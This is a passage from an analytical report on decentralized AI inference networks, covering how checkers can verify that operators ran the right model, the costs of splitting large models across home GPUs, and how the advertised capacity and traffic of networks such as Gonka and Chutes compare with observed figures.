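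A more basic problem is that a fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A cheat could write the answer with a small model, run it through the large model in one pass and submit a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing, because the cheat still has to run the large model. But by their own estimate, that pass, which is also how answers are checked, takes only a fifth to a third as long as writing the answer with the large model. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, the cheat spends 30% to 43% of what an honest operator would.

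Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking how the model chose each text token. The model gives every candidate a score, the software adds random noise, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a seed, so a checker with the same seed can reproduce it:

```
total(i) = score(i) + temperature × noise(i)
gap = total(checker's choice) − total(machine owner's choice)
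```

Suppose the checker's totals are 9.1 for "river", 9.0 for "stream" and 5.0 for "bank". If the machine owner's answer has "stream", its total is only 0.1 below the highest, a gap that rounding could explain. If it has "bank", the gap is 4.1, which is suspicious. Over 98% of text tokens match exactly in honest runs, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with honest runs from different GPUs pooled. A score of 1 means the method separated honest from altered runs perfectly while limiting false alarms to 1%, and 0.5 is about as good as guessing.

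| Change by the machine owner | 100 text tokens | 1,000 text tokens | 10,000 text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The most profitable of these changes, 4-bit weights, is easy to catch with 1,000 tokens of text, which is only a few answers. The method missed the temperature change altogether, but that change would matter much less to a network. A network could catch it by checking on the same hardware used for serving, or by combining the gaps in other ways.

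Above temperature zero, Token-DiFR works only if the checker can set the seed and knows how the machine owner's software uses it. At temperature zero there is no noise, so no seed is needed, which is how Karvonen and colleagues could test the five Llama providers. A cheat could therefore run the right model only at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts text for the large one to correct.

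Their other method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and can detect 4-bit weights from just two text tokens. It needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC but can be forged in the same way, so they recommend using both DiFR methods where the stakes are high. *VeriLLM* (2025) also compares internal values, on a random selection of work, and settles disputes on a blockchain. The paper estimates that checking costs about 1% as much as inference.

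### Fraud proofs and zero-knowledge proofs

*opML* (2024) accepts every result unless someone objects. If someone does, the machine owner and the challenger compare their records of the calculation at the halfway point. If they agree there, the error must be in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving until they reach a single instruction, which the blockchain itself runs. A calculation of a trillion instructions takes about 40 halvings. As in *Proof of Sampling*, both sides have to use arithmetic that always rounds the same way.

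This method needs little extra computation when nobody objects, but challengers need time to respond. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives a typical wait of seven days before a result is final, and notes that a dispute can expose the customer's prompt. *Fortytwo* (2025) considers the wait too long for most practical uses. That seems too harsh for chat, where the customer can read the answer at once and only the machine owner has to wait for payment. But the wait is a serious problem for a program that moves money based on the answer. *Fortytwo* also reports that one network using this method processed millions of requests without a successful attack, but that record would not include substitutions that no one challenged.

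Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a second run. The machine owner produces a proof that a particular model turned the prompt into the answer, and anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights. But these proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues report that *ZKTorch* (2025) takes about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per text token for Llama 2 7B.

According to Ong and colleagues, zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 986 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to verify it. Karvonen and colleagues quote the same numbers, but as the times to produce a commitment, which ties the machine owner to particular data, and then the proof. Both papers multiply the numbers by 2,000 to get about 23 and 18 days for a long answer, which assumes a separate proof for each text token. One proof of a single pass over the finished answer might cover all 2,000 tokens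 and take far less time, but even 803 seconds is too long to add to every chat message.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, and its proofs grow only slowly as the calculation gets larger. Small proofs are easy to send and store, but the machine owner still has to do the work of producing them.

### Earnings as collateral

Since checking every answer is too expensive, Lin and Zhang ask how few checks would make cheating unprofitable. In their design the network holds each payment for a week, and a worker caught cheating loses everything it is still owed. Cheating doesn't pay if:

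```
p × d × (B + E) ≥ g
```

Here p is the probability that the network audits a job, and d is the probability that an audit of a dishonest job detects the cheating. B is any bond the worker paid on joining, E is its pending earnings, and g is what it gains by cheating on one job. The left side is the expected loss from cheating once.

A worker with no bond who completes 2,000 equally paid jobs a day has 14,000 payments pending after a week. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating on a job gains at most one payment, because honest work would otherwise lose money. If audits detect 90% of cheating, the audit rate p must be at least 1 / (0.9 × 14,000), or one job in 12,600. That is about 0.16 audits a day. Lin and Zhang double this for safety to about 0.32, or one audit every three days.

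A worker with ten times as many jobs also has ten times as much money pending, so the network can audit a tenth as large a share of them, which keeps the number of audits per worker at 0.32 a day. New workers have little to lose, so the network always audits their first job and then gradually lowers the share it audits. This takes about 21 replays for the worker in this example. The bond can be as small as 11% of one payment, so someone with one GPU and no savings could join.

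Workers must not know in advance which jobs the network will audit. Lin and Zhang select jobs by combining the worker's receipt with a random number that becomes public only after the network has logged the receipt. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check which jobs were due for an audit, so the operator can't secretly exempt a favored worker.

These audits discourage cheating but don't protect individual answers. At this audit rate, a worker that started cheating on every job would go undetected for 3.5 days on average. It would then lose up to 14,000 payments, more than it gained by cheating, but customers would already have received about 7,000 bad answers.

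Lin and Zhang also derive a limit on wrongful accusations. Let f be the probability that an audit flags an honest job, and suppose honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to such mistakes. More pending earnings let the network audit less often, but they also make each mistake more expensive. The two effects cancel out, which leaves a condition on the audit alone:

```
f / d ≤ acceptable loss / gain from cheating
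```

Both quantities on the right are shares of a payment, here 0.01 and 1. With 90% detection, f can't exceed 0.9%. If f is 0.1%, the network can choose from a comfortable range of audit rates, but if it is 1%, no rate works. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, LLMmap had an f of 3% and a d of 95%, which puts f at about three times the limit. Token-DiFR's standard setting of 1% false alarms is also slightly too high, but a network could set a stricter threshold and check more tokens per audit.

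BeeNet already combines replays with a seven-day wait for payment, but Lin and Zhang's test of it gives only a little evidence about f. Sixteen of their requests used two models with randomness turned off, and each model's answers were identical word for word. Even if 10% of honest runs differed, which is more than ten times the limit, all of these answers would still match about one time in five. Only one GPU label appeared among the answers, so the test also left out the mixed hardware that makes honest runs differ.

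Lin and Zhang calculate that a graphics card owner on BeeNet earns $0.056 per million text tokens, but a card that handles one request at a time uses $0.078 of electricity to produce them. Cheating could then save more than the whole payment, contrary to their assumption. Doubling the audit rate would still deter cheating, but honest owners would lose money and have no reason to join. If the card handles enough requests at once to produce 400 text tokens a second, the electricity cost falls to $0.019 per million tokens and honest work becomes profitable.

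### Collusion and repeated cheating

Lin and Zhang assume that auditors don't collude with workers. This is hard to guarantee on an open network, where one person can own many machines under different names. If a third of audits went to auditors colluding with a cheating worker, only two-thirds would count, and the network would need 0.48 replays per worker per day instead of 0.32, which is still little computation. Auditors who falsely accuse competitors are a bigger problem, because more auditing gives them more opportunities. If they received 1% of audits and flagged every job, their accusations alone would push f above its 0.9% limit. Lin and Zhang suggest appeals and several independent auditors, but both take time and money.

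Repeated cheating matters most in networks that take only part of a cheat's collateral. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) examines this case. Suppose an owner has locked up 100 coins, saves 0.2 coins a round by cheating, faces a 1% chance of an audit and loses 20% of the remaining collateral if caught. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.2 coins, so cheating breaks even. After one detection only 80 coins remain, so the expected loss falls to 0.16 coins while cheating still saves 0.2.

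To deter an owner who thinks ahead, the starting collateral has to satisfy a stricter condition:

```
c × α × S ≥ Δ × (1 + δ × c × α / (1 − δ))
```

S is the collateral, c the chance of an audit, α the share the owner loses and Δ the saving per round. The new term, δ, is roughly the chance that the owner will still be in business next round. When δ is 0.95, the owner in the example needs only 3.8% more collateral, but when δ is 0.999 it needs about three times as much.

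Shang and colleagues use a model and published settings, not observed cheating, to estimate that a cheating provider could earn 5.4% to 8.2% more than an honest one on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% more on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% more on Sertn AVS. They also find that expelling providers whose collateral runs low makes almost no difference. That result depends on treating each day as one round with about a 1% or lower chance of an audit, so that expulsion takes 1,000 to 10,000 days. A network that might audit any of thousands of daily requests would expel a persistent cheat much sooner, and the cheat would lose the income it could have earned honestly after that.

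Gonka's 2025 design takes 20% of a cheating host's collateral, so a similar gap could arise there unless Gonka also excludes the host. Lin and Zhang avoid the gap by taking all pending earnings and suspending the worker. Simulations by Shang and colleagues support this approach: cheats who lost everything ended up 84% to 87% worse off than honest providers. But an honest provider also loses everything after a false alarm, so many networks take only part.

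Shang and colleagues compromise by auditing suspicious owners more often, increasing the penalty for those with a bad record and keeping collateral locked for some time after an owner leaves. In their simulation with a basic penalty of 20%, the best steady cheating strategy still made a profit of about 2.9%, and raising the penalty to 30% removed that profit. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) agrees that networks that audit by sampling must rely heavily on reputation, because the collateral needed would often be too large. Relying on reputation makes it harder for newcomers to compete, even honest ones.

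### What a check leaves out

A checker needs the prompt, the answer, the weights and the settings, but not the customer's name or purpose. Lin and Zhang's signed record of a job lists the model, software versions, price, deadline and a scrambled summary of the prompt. Participants sign with keys they can create at will. Rerunning the job as a check would therefore give the same result for a student as for someone another provider had cut off the day before.

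Audits can't detect refusals either. The network picks jobs to audit from the receipts for completed jobs, and a request that a gateway refuses has no receipt. A gateway could therefore refuse the same customer repeatedly even if all the machines behind it passed their audits.

Replaying a job shows the prompt to another stranger, since the auditor needs it to run the model. Lin and Zhang would restrict access to prompts until the waiting period ends and then delete them. During that time, an auditor could read a prompt and see that it asked for something dangerous, but the auditor's only task is to decide whether the right model produced the answer.

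## Splitting one large model across many small machines

Gonka and Chutes both require hardware that few home computers have, so much of their capacity probably sits in data centers. A court or regulator can reach a few data centers more easily than thousands of households. A network that served strong models from gaming cards in homes and offices would therefore be harder to pressure. The main obstacles are the memory these models need and the time data takes to travel between machines.

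### How many cards a leading model needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the strongest open-weight model of late 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, according to the company's official description, *Kimi K3*.

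The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, or 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Bits per parameter | All weights | Average layer | Cards needed for the weights | Cards needed if each holds whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,800 GB | 30.1 GB | 88 | 93 |
| 4 | 1,400 GB | 15.1 GB | 44 | 47 |

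Even 47 cards is probably too few. Two layers leave less than 2 gigabytes free on each card, and that space must also hold the attention cache, the stored record of the conversation so far. Moonshot's 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists several parts of the model, including the attention layers, that Moonshot didn't compress. One layer per card, or 93 cards, is a safer estimate. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) quotes $2,000 per card, so 93 cards would cost $186,000. A card with 8 or 12 gigabytes couldn't hold even one layer.

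Using 8 bits would gain little, because Moonshot trained the model to run at 4 bits. K3 is also a "mixture of experts", which means each text token uses only part of the model, about 104 billion parameters. This saves computation but not memory, since the next one may need a different part.

### What the internet adds to each text token

Swarms divide a model by layers, a method called pipeline splitting. After the last layers, the result returns to the customer's software, which has to pick the next text token before the chain can start again. Every text token therefore requires a full pass through all the machines.

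Each transfer is small. K3's layers pass on 7,168 numbers per text token, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each, which a connection of 100 megabits per second can send in just over a millisecond. The travel time is the problem:

```
time per answer = text tokens × (computing time per text token + hops × delay per hop)
```

The number of hops is the number of machines plus one, to include the customer's computer. *Scalable Joint Resource Allocation for SLO-Constrained LLM Inference in Heterogeneous GPU Clouds* (2026) uses a similar sum for data-center GPUs.

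For K3, the cards have to read about 52 gigabytes of weights per text token (104 billion parameters at 4 bits). An RTX 5090 reads up to 1.8 terabytes a second, so the computing takes at least 29 milliseconds over the whole chain. If 47 machines are in homes around one country, with a delay of 20 milliseconds per hop, the 48 hops add 960 milliseconds. Each text token then takes 989 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 text tokens would take about 16 minutes.

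| Delay per hop | Speed with 47 machines | Speed with 93 machines | Time for 1,000 text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 3.7 text tokens/s | 2.0 text tokens/s | 4 to 8 minutes |
| 20 ms | 1.0 text tokens/s | 0.5 text tokens/s | 16 to 32 minutes |
| 50 ms | 0.4 text tokens/s | 0.2 text tokens/s | 40 to 79 minutes |

The hosted version of K3 produces 62 text tokens a second, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. That is 16 milliseconds per text token, less than a single 20-millisecond hop, so faster cards wouldn't let a model split across machines match that speed. K3 also writes out its reasoning before every answer, so 1,000 text tokens is a fairly short response.

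Speculative decoding would help, because K3 could check several drafted text tokens in one trip through the machines. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a draft model for K3 that predicts seven at a time. Even if every prediction were right, the 47 machines would produce only about eight text tokens a second at 20 milliseconds per hop.

The other common way to divide a model, tensor splitting, gives each machine a slice of every layer. The machines have to combine their results at every layer, which is why *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) describes tensor splitting as unsuitable for the internet. With one 20-millisecond exchange per layer, K3 would need at least 1.9 seconds per text token, even if only two machines shared the work.

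### Swarms in practice

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) showed that volunteers could run a very large model this way. The system ran BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on 14 servers in Europe and North America. Some servers belonged to individuals and others to university labs, and some used gaming cards such as the RTX 3060. Together they produced 0.83 tokens a second.

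The customer's software finds the machines through a directory spread across the participants, measures the delay to each, and picks the fastest chain. There is no gateway that could cancel an account. A volunteer could still ignore a customer, but any other volunteer running the same layers could take over.

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of delay by splitting Llama 2 70B across three servers. Raising the round-trip time from under 5 milliseconds to 100 reduced the speed from 2.29 to 1.57 text tokens a second. Each text token took an extra 200 milliseconds, almost exactly what the formula predicts for four hops of 50 milliseconds each. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second made no difference. But with BLOOM on 12 simulated servers, the same delay added about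 950 milliseconds rather than the predicted 650, so the speeds in the K3 table may be too high.

The main alternative to Petals was offloading, in which one computer keeps the weights in ordinary memory and copies them to its GPU as needed. For BLOOM, the 14 servers were more than four times as fast as offloading's theoretical maximum. The advantage would be smaller for K3, because each text token uses so little of the model. Copying the 52 gigabytes needed for each token would take about 1.7 seconds at the 31.5 gigabytes a second that Borzunov and colleagues assume. One computer with 1.4 terabytes of ordinary memory could therefore reach more than half the speed of the 47-card swarm.

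In its instructions for Petals, BigScience advertises speeds of up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B and 4 for Falcon 180B. But development seems to have stalled. The last code change was on September 7, 2024, according to an ecosyste.ms record updated in May 2026. Existing swarms can continue without updates, but a model as different as K3 would need new code.

Parallax tries to get more speed from similar hardware through better planning. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLAX*, argue that Petals makes poor use of its machines because it has no overall plan for assigning layers. Their scheduler works in two phases. The first decides how many copies of the model to set up and which machines hold which layers. It keeps each copy within one region and compares plans with this score:

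```
score = copies^α / (computing time + average machines per copy × delay between machines)
```

More copies let the network serve more customers at once, while fewer machines per copy make each answer faster. The setting α determines how much the extra copies count. Suppose a network has two large cards that can each hold half the model and four small ones that can each hold a quarter. It could run one copy on the large cards alone, or add a second on the small ones, which would raise the average from two machines per copy to three. If α is 0.3, computing takes 50 milliseconds and the network delay is 10 milliseconds, two copies score higher than one (0.0154 to 0.0143). If the delay is 100 milliseconds, one copy scores higher (0.0040 to 0.0035), so the scheduler would leave the four small cards idle.

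Once it has chosen a plan, Parallax shifts layers toward the faster machines in each copy of the model. In the second phase, the scheduler picks a chain of machines for each request. Every machine publishes its current speed and delays every second or two, and the scheduler uses these to find the fastest chain through all the layers. A chain can use machines from different copies, which helps to avoid the busy ones.

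Tong and colleagues compared Parallax with HexGen, another system for mixed hardware, by running Qwen3-32B at 16-bit and 8-bit precision on five RTX 5090 machines and two RTX 4090 machines. Parallax handled 1.58 times as many requests on average and 3.6 times as many at best (0.40 a second instead of 0.11). Its latency was lower by a factor of 1.66 on average. In one test, the paper reports that 99% of requests finished within 78.1 milliseconds on Parallax and 207.0 milliseconds on HexGen. Seconds seem more likely, because a full answer would take far more than 78 milliseconds with a 10-millisecond delay between machines.

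These are substantial gains over HexGen, but they are weak evidence for how well splitting would work on home computers, because the machines were in data centers. Qwen3-32B would also take up only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a single RTX 5090 could run it without splitting. There is even less evidence for office computers. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) splits models across PCs with Intel's built-in graphics, but it doesn't compare its speed with that of Petals or Parallax because those systems use different hardware.

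### When a machine drops out mid-answer

When a machine disconnects, the network loses that machine's part of the attention cache. The simplest response is to start the answer again. Another option is to store no cache and reprocess the whole text for every new token, which is slow even when nothing fails. In Petals, the customer's software keeps a copy of what it sent to each machine. If one disappears, the software finds another with the same layers and resends the saved data to rebuild the missing part of the cache, while the other machines keep theirs.

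Borzunov and colleagues compared the three methods using a small version of BLOOM on four GPUs in one computer. They simulated failures at different rates per transfer and measured the speed, in text tokens per second, for a sequence of 1,024 text tokens:

| Method | No failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 15.5 | 11.8 | 0.48 | Unfinished after an hour |
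| Store no cache | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Replay to a replacement | 10.7 | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

This protection matters most for long chains. If each of 47 home machines disconnected once a day on average, at least one would drop out during about 42% of the 16-minute answers in the K3 example. Replaying 1,000 text tokens to a replacement requires sending about 14 megabytes, which takes around a second at 100 megabits per second. A coding agent with 100,000 text tokens of history would have to send 1.4 gigabytes, which takes almost two minutes at the same speed.

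All this assumes that a replacement is ready. Keeping a spare for every layer would double the number of cards to at least 94. Without spares, another machine has to load the missing layers. If it doesn't have a copy, downloading two K3 layers at the same connection speed takes about 40 minutes.

Parallax reassigns layers when a machine's departure leaves part of the model missing or the load seriously unbalanced. Tong and colleagues report that it can work out a new plan for 256 GPUs in under 10 milliseconds, but they don't measure how long the machines take to load their new layers or how many unfinished answers fail.

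### Which models and jobs suit home hardware

Models of up to about 30 billion parameters suit these networks well, mainly because they don't need to be split across machines. Knoop and Holtmann ran four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on one or two gaming cards rented through the marketplace Vast. Compressing the models to 4 bits typically reduced quality by 2% to 4%, and they estimate that electricity costs $0.001 to $0.04 per million text tokens. Cheap cards worked well for short requests, but long documents needed an RTX 5090. A customer who can afford that card can also run the model at home, where no provider can revoke access.

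For models that fit on one machine, the network only has to find a machine that holds the whole model, so the internet delay applies once per request instead of once per token. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) designed WWW.Serve for this purpose. A busy server passes a request to another server and pays it in credits. Servers that stake more credits are more likely to receive work, and each server sets its own rules for what it accepts. To check quality, the network sends some requests to two servers, and other participants judge which answer is better. The server with the worse answer forfeits part of its stake. In tests, WWW.Serve increased the share of requests that met their speed targets by up to 1.5 times and reduced latency by up to 27.6%. *OpenTela* (2026) joins separately run academic clusters in a similar way.

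A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, slightly more than one RTX 5090 holds. Two of these cards in the same computer can hold it and avoid the delay of sending data over the internet. A model of this size split across three machines on Petals ran at about two tokens a second, which is slow for chat but might be acceptable to a patient user.

Larger models can still do useful work on dispersed hardware if no one is waiting for a particular answer. In the 47-card example, each card works for only about 0.6 milliseconds of every 989, so it could process other requests in between. If the cards had enough memory for every request's cache, 100 simultaneous requests would produce around 100 text tokens a second in total, though each customer would still receive only one a second. BloomBee, the system in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet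 Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, targets this kind of offline work and processes up to 1.76 times as much text as earlier systems such as Petals. It would suit translating an archive overnight, but not running a coding agent, because each of the agent's steps has to wait for the previous one.

Interactive use of a model like K3 still needs servers with several linked GPUs. vLLM recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest setup. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* includes a layout with 32 older H200s, which is also a pipeline but has only four stages of eight GPUs each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for larger deployments, according to SemiAnalysis.

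Home computers could take over a small part of this work. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) runs the small model that drafts text on a remote machine and keeps the large model in a data center. In a test between data centers on the US East Coast, this moved half of the drafting to the remote machine without slowing the answers. But the data center still has to run the large model for every answer, so its owner can stop the service.

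## How much capacity the networks have and how reliable it is

Many networks advertise how many GPUs they have, but a customer can learn little from that number. Some of the GPUs may be fake, switched off or busy with someone else's work, and others may be unable to hold the model the customer wants.

### From registered GPUs to paying customers

Announcements tend to mix up four numbers: the GPUs that owners have registered, the GPUs that have passed a hardware test, the GPUs that a new customer could rent now, and the text tokens that paying customers receive. If owners register 10,000 GPUs, 7,000 pass the test, and existing customers occupy 6,500 of those, a new customer can rent at most 500. That customer still can't run a model that needs eight linked GPUs if the free ones are all in separate machines.

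People can easily inflate a network's public GPU count. In April 2024, people hoping to collect a planned coin reward connected fake GPUs to the GPU marketplace io.net, which included them in its public count. The company responded with stricter logins and with test calculations meant to detect machines without the hardware their owners claimed.

A real GPU that passes its test may still have no customers. Pearl is a blockchain that rewards miners for multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in running an AI model. Miners can compete for rewards with calculations that answer a customer's prompt, but the chain also accepts calculations that serve no customer. The crypto investment firm Galaxy (2026) reported that Pearl's computing power grew quickly after launch, with little sign that it was serving real requests.

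### Gonka's hardware and its traffic

Gonka has published three sets of figures that seem hard to reconcile:

| Date | Hardware | Text tokens a day | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2025 | 10,729 H100 equivalents | Nearly 100 million | Over 30 |
| February 2, 2026 | Nearly 14,000 H100 equivalents | Not given | About 20 |
| April 2026 | More than 4,000 GPUs | Not given | Over 26 |

The December figures come from the crypto news site Coinlive. For the February figures, Coinlive (2026) cited GonkaScan, a website that displays the network's data. The April figures come from *A Decentralized Network for High-Efficiency AI Compute*, a talk by one of Gonka's creators (Matveeva, 2026).

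An H100 equivalent measures computing power, so a GPU twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. For 4,000 GPUs to supply 14,000 equivalents, they would have to be 3.5 times as fast as an H100 on average. But in the February report, H100s, H200s and the older A100s supplied over 80% of the power, or more than 11,200 equivalents. Even if all of those were H200s and each counted as two H100s, there would have been more than 5,600 of them. Either Gonka lost a lot of hardware between February and April, or the February figure was too high. Gonka also finished replacing its hardware test in early February, so the December and February figures may not measure quite the same thing.

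The February report's growth rate of about 52% a month is also misleading. It is measured from roughly 6,000 equivalents in early December, but the network had already reached 10,729 by December 17 and grew by about 18% a month from then until February.

Gonka handled very little traffic for a network of its size. Its 100 million text tokens a day came to about 9,300 for each of its 10,729 equivalents, or one token every nine seconds. Nineteen simultaneous answers, generated around the clock at the speed of the hosted Kimi K3, would match that daily traffic, or fewer if the 100 million included customers' prompts.

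Coinlive's December report cited growth in usage as evidence of strong demand. It counted more than 2,000 daily users, which works out to about 50,000 text tokens each, but didn't say how many of them paid. Gonka's initial period of free inference seems to have ended only around the end of November, judging by the epoch numbers in the February report.

In December, almost all of Gonka's computing power was available to customers who wanted one of its models. If traffic had stayed at 100 million text tokens a day while the hardware shrank to 4,000 GPUs, each GPU would have handled only one token every 3.5 seconds. Spare capacity like this makes a network more robust, because many hosts can leave before customers notice.

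### Akash and io.net

Text tokens are a poor measure of a GPU marketplace, because no shared gateway counts what the models on leased machines read and write. A better measure is utilization:

```
utilization = GPUs under lease / GPUs that owners offer
```

Owners want high utilization, but someone who has just lost access to another provider needs idle GPUs. At 90% utilization, a marketplace with 1,000 GPUs has 100 left, and those may be the ones other customers didn't want. Akash records its leases on a blockchain, so outsiders can check how many GPUs are leased. The number on offer is harder to verify because it depends on what owners report about their idle machines. There don't seem to be independent figures for current utilization on Akash or io.net.

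Both also sell inference by the text token, partly through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many inference providers. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) reports that on August 26, AkashML, the inference service on Akash, handled 26.1 billion text tokens through OpenRouter and io.net handled 2.5 billion. Vantage estimates that customers paid $11,500 for the AkashML tokens and $307 for the io.net tokens.

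Pine Analytics estimates that an H100 costs $40 to $50 a day. At that rate, io.net's $307 would pay for six or seven H100s, and AkashML's $11,500 would pay for 230 to 290. These inference services are small businesses, though the hourly rentals could be many times larger.

### Chutes' 160 billion text tokens a day

Chutes has claimed to serve 160 billion text tokens a day. Own Your Mind compared this with the traffic OpenRouter reported for Chutes in early 2026. That traffic peaked at about 42 billion tokens on February 7, fell to between 8 and 12 billion a day by late March, and was about 6.8 billion a day in April, less than a twentieth of the claimed figure.

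Own Your Mind offered three possible explanations. Most of Chutes' customers might not use OpenRouter, the 160 billion figure might be out of date, or it might never have been accurate.

The second explanation has the best support. According to TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, which summarizes an update by a Chutes core developer, 160 billion was the total for a single day. At that time, Chutes could get an H200 node for about $0.77 an hour through miners' coin rewards. GPUs then became scarce and expensive, and owners began demanding longer commitments. Chutes' stock of GPUs had fallen by about two-thirds since December 2025.

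The first explanation is probably partly right as well. The $1.3 million that Chutes' team reported for 90 days is about $14,400 a day. That would buy about 103 billion text tokens a day at the March rate of $0.14 per million, or about 52 billion at July's 90-day average of $0.28. Both results are well above the traffic on OpenRouter. The revenue and prices all come from Chutes, so this isn't an independent check, and the periods may not match.

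Chutes' public *Network Stats* page reports text tokens, revenue and users. The user count leaves out people who reach Chutes through services such as OpenRouter. Outsiders can't verify the traffic that comes directly to Chutes.

Own Your Mind traced the February peak to one model, DeepSeek R1T2 Chimera, which OpenRouter was sending to Chutes by default. Traffic that arrives this way can disappear just as quickly. Later figures suggest Chutes' traffic on OpenRouter settled at around 10 billion text tokens a day. Vantage lists 9.6 billion for August 26, and OpenRouter's *Providers* (2026) 11.6 billion for a day in September.

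In the spring, OpenRouter's provider list showed Chutes serving 20 billion text tokens a day, or 0.8% of the total across all providers. By August 26, its share had fallen to about 0.05%. OpenRouter grew a great deal over the same period.

Chutes lost two-thirds of its hardware, apparently because other buyers offered the machines' owners more money. It planned to respond by raising prices, recruiting new suppliers and dropping unprofitable models. It offered 18 models on OpenRouter in April and six in September. Chutes had not refused anyone, but a customer who relied on a model it no longer offered would have had to find it elsewhere.

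### The share of crypto-linked providers

Seven AI providers with roots in cryptocurrency processed a total of 226 billion text tokens a day in October, 7.5 times the January level, according to EconoTimes' late November article *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). Venice, the only one of the seven that the article names, handled about 87 billion of these tokens a day through OpenRouter.

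OpenRouter as a whole handled 790 trillion text tokens in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). That is about 25.5 trillion a day, of which the seven providers' 226 billion would be 0.9%.

This comparison makes sense only if the 226 billion is all OpenRouter traffic, which EconoTimes states only for Venice's part. The January figure suggests that it is, because dividing 226 billion by the group's 7.5-fold growth gives about 30 billion a day, much less than Chutes alone claimed to serve through all its channels. If so, the group grew rapidly but much more slowly than the rest of OpenRouter, whose traffic rose almost 25-fold between January and October. The group's share would have dropped from about 3% to 0.9%. Galaxy similarly estimated that crypto-linked providers handled 0.5% to 1% of OpenRouter's text tokens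 in the three months before its July report.

Vantage's August list includes seven providers that could make up the group:

| Provider | Text tokens on August 26 | Estimated customer spending |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | 69.6 billion | $60,300 |
| Venice | 54.0 billion | $23,800 |
| AkashML | 26.1 billion | $11,500 |
| Darkbloom | 10.5 billion | $803 |
| Chutes | 9.6 billion | $9,600 |
| Ambient | 6.9 billion | $2,700 |
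| io.net | 2.5 billion | $307 |
| All seven | 179.2 billion | About $109,000 |

These may not be the same seven, since NEAR AI also appeared on OpenRouter's list by September. Together the providers in the table handled about 1% of the 18.4 trillion text tokens Vantage recorded that day and received about 0.6% of the estimated $17 million customers spent.

Over two-thirds of their text tokens went through two companies, Venice and Phala. The other five handled 55.6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of OpenRouter's traffic. That share is more relevant to networks of independent machine owners, but it is probably a little too high because some of those owners are likely to be data centers.

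Venice reached about 120 billion text tokens a day in mid-November. Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion a day from OpenRouter, according to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, until OpenRouter disconnected it on November 11. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, so Phala lost most of its requests at once, regardless of whether its GPUs were still working.

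By contrast, Vantage reports in its latest comparison, dated November 27, that Pearl Research, the company behind the Pearl blockchain, gained 0.7 percentage points of OpenRouter's text tokens. Its share must therefore have been at least 0.7%. OpenRouter was handling roughly 34 to 37 trillion text tokens a day, so Pearl must have been serving at least about 240 billion a day, more than the entire group of seven in October.

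Galaxy's description of idle mining power may therefore be out of date, but it isn't clear that independent miners are doing this work. In May, Pearl and Together.ai launched a service priced over 25% below Together.ai's standard rate, with Pearl's mining rewards covering the discount. Together.ai is a conventional provider, so a large amount of "crypto" inference could run in ordinary data centers under the same arrangement.

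### What the traffic figures leave out

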